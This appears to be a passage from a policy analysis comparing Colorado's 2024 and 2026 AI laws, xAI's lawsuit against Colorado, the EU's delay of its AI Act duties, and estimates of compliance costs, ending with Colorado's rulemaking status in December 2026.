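The 2026 act replaces a stricter law that Colorado passed in 2024. The 2024 act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) lists further duties for deployers, including a risk management policy, annual impact assessments and annual reviews.

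| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Influence needed | Substantial factor | Material influence |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk policy, impact assessments and annual reviews | Required | Dropped |
| Notices to the people affected | Required | Required |
| Human review of adverse outcomes | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Colorado legislators had already moved the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026 when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April. xAI argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change its Grok model's output to fit the state's views on fairness, and that Colorado was regulating conduct far outside its borders. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*, the department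 objected that the law made companies guard against unintended discriminatory effects while allowing some discrimination intended to promote diversity.

A work group set up by the governor proposed a narrower framework in March. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the attorney general to suspend enforcement of the Colorado AI Act, and the legislature passed the new act in May. National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the search for a replacement partly to pressure from the Trump administration.

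Opponents of heavy duties can fairly cite this as evidence that such duties are hard to keep in law, but it doesn't show how well they work. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that the state never implemented the 2024 act, so no company filed an assessment under it and nobody measured what an assessment cost or revealed.

### Europe waits for its standards

The EU kept the AI Act's heavy duties but postponed them. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because preparations for applying the rules weren't finished. The Act sets general requirements, for example on data quality and human oversight, and relies on technical standards to turn them into specifications engineers can follow. The standards bodies were running late, several member states hadn't yet named the authorities that would supervise the rules, and the Commission's own guidance was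 behind schedule.

A supplier in that position would have to guess what "appropriate" human oversight meant, pay for it, and perhaps pay again when the standard came out. Digital-rights groups replied that the delay leaves people unprotected while companies keep selling the systems, and that it rewards those who prepared least. Both points seem right. The critics' argument is strongest for duties that need no technical standard, such as telling people that a high-risk system helped decide their case. The EU could have let those duties begin on time.

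### What compliance costs

Businesses have made much the same complaints about Colorado's lighter act. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. He objected that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs and that parts of the draft went beyond the statute. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also feared conflicts with existing laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) adds that a national employer with one recruiting system may face different duties in each state.

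On the other side, the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations urged the state to strengthen the rules. Colorado law also lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of a proposed rule's publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A small business that doesn't follow the state register could miss that deadline.

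The best-known cost estimates come from the European Commission, which made them in 2021, before anyone had to comply with the AI Act. It estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value. Deployers would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

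Those figures leave out the largest item, a quality management system. The study behind them estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The setup cost would be about €10,000 to €17,000 per product for a supplier with 20 high-risk products, but a supplier with a single product would pay more than the product was worth. Later in 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, used the study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. Some of the study's researchers objected that this treated every company as starting from nothing and applied costs meant for high-risk systems far too widely.

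Staff at California's privacy agency estimated in 2025 that narrowing its draft rules would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt about 90% of the businesses originally covered, according to the news site CalMatters. If both estimates refer to the same duties, the average cost for the businesses still covered would rise by about 70%, so the saving would come from exempting businesses, not from lighter paperwork.

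The closest evidence on how these duties affect innovation comes from privacy law. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that new app launches fell by half. This is a serious warning about fixed costs, although apps are cheap to make and abandon, and a fraud model for a benefits office isn't. Lost apps are also easier to count than wrongful refusals prevented. None of these estimates measures errors avoided, so they can't show whether the duties are worth their cost. In the case of Robodebt, a finished legal opinion would have cost very little compared with the A$2.4 billion in repayments and compensation.

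The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss, and Colorado's rule-makers tried to answer it. Under the October draft, a score, ranking or recommendation is presumed to have had a material influence if the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision agreed with it. The deployer can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that someone with real authority independently analysed substantial primary evidence. Crenshaw wanted the presumption narrowed to match the statute. Still, companies can plan more easily around a presumption with a list of relevant evidence than around the words "non-de minimis factor" alone. Business groups wanted more certainty and a smaller scope, and the draft mostly offered more certainty.

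### Colorado in December 2026

On 11 August, the attorney general's office published its first draft rules, which extended duties to developers in the middle of the supply chain (Byte Back, 2026). A revised draft followed on 6 October, after more than 60 comments, and a public hearing took place on 26 October. The Department of Law adopted the final rules on 19 November. They take effect 20 days after publication, once the attorney general has issued a formal opinion on them.

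xAI's lawsuit is still open. The company has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the new act, and to amend its complaint if it needs to, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December. Some of its original arguments will need rewriting, because the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone. Its objections to compelled disclosure and to Colorado's reach beyond its borders could survive.

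Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and not until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. Companies will therefore have duties from 1 January that no one can yet enforce. Moore & Van Allen note that xAI may not file the motion. If it doesn't, the parties would presumably have to ask the court to lift the restriction.

Enforcement will be gentle even then. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw criticises that phrase because it is undefined and doesn't bind later decisions. A company that can fix a violation generally gets 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. That provision expires on 1 January 2030, a year earlier than the "through 2030" in Barnes & Thornburg's note. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the act in the first financial year,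 assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. From January 2028, the attorney general must report annually how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation.
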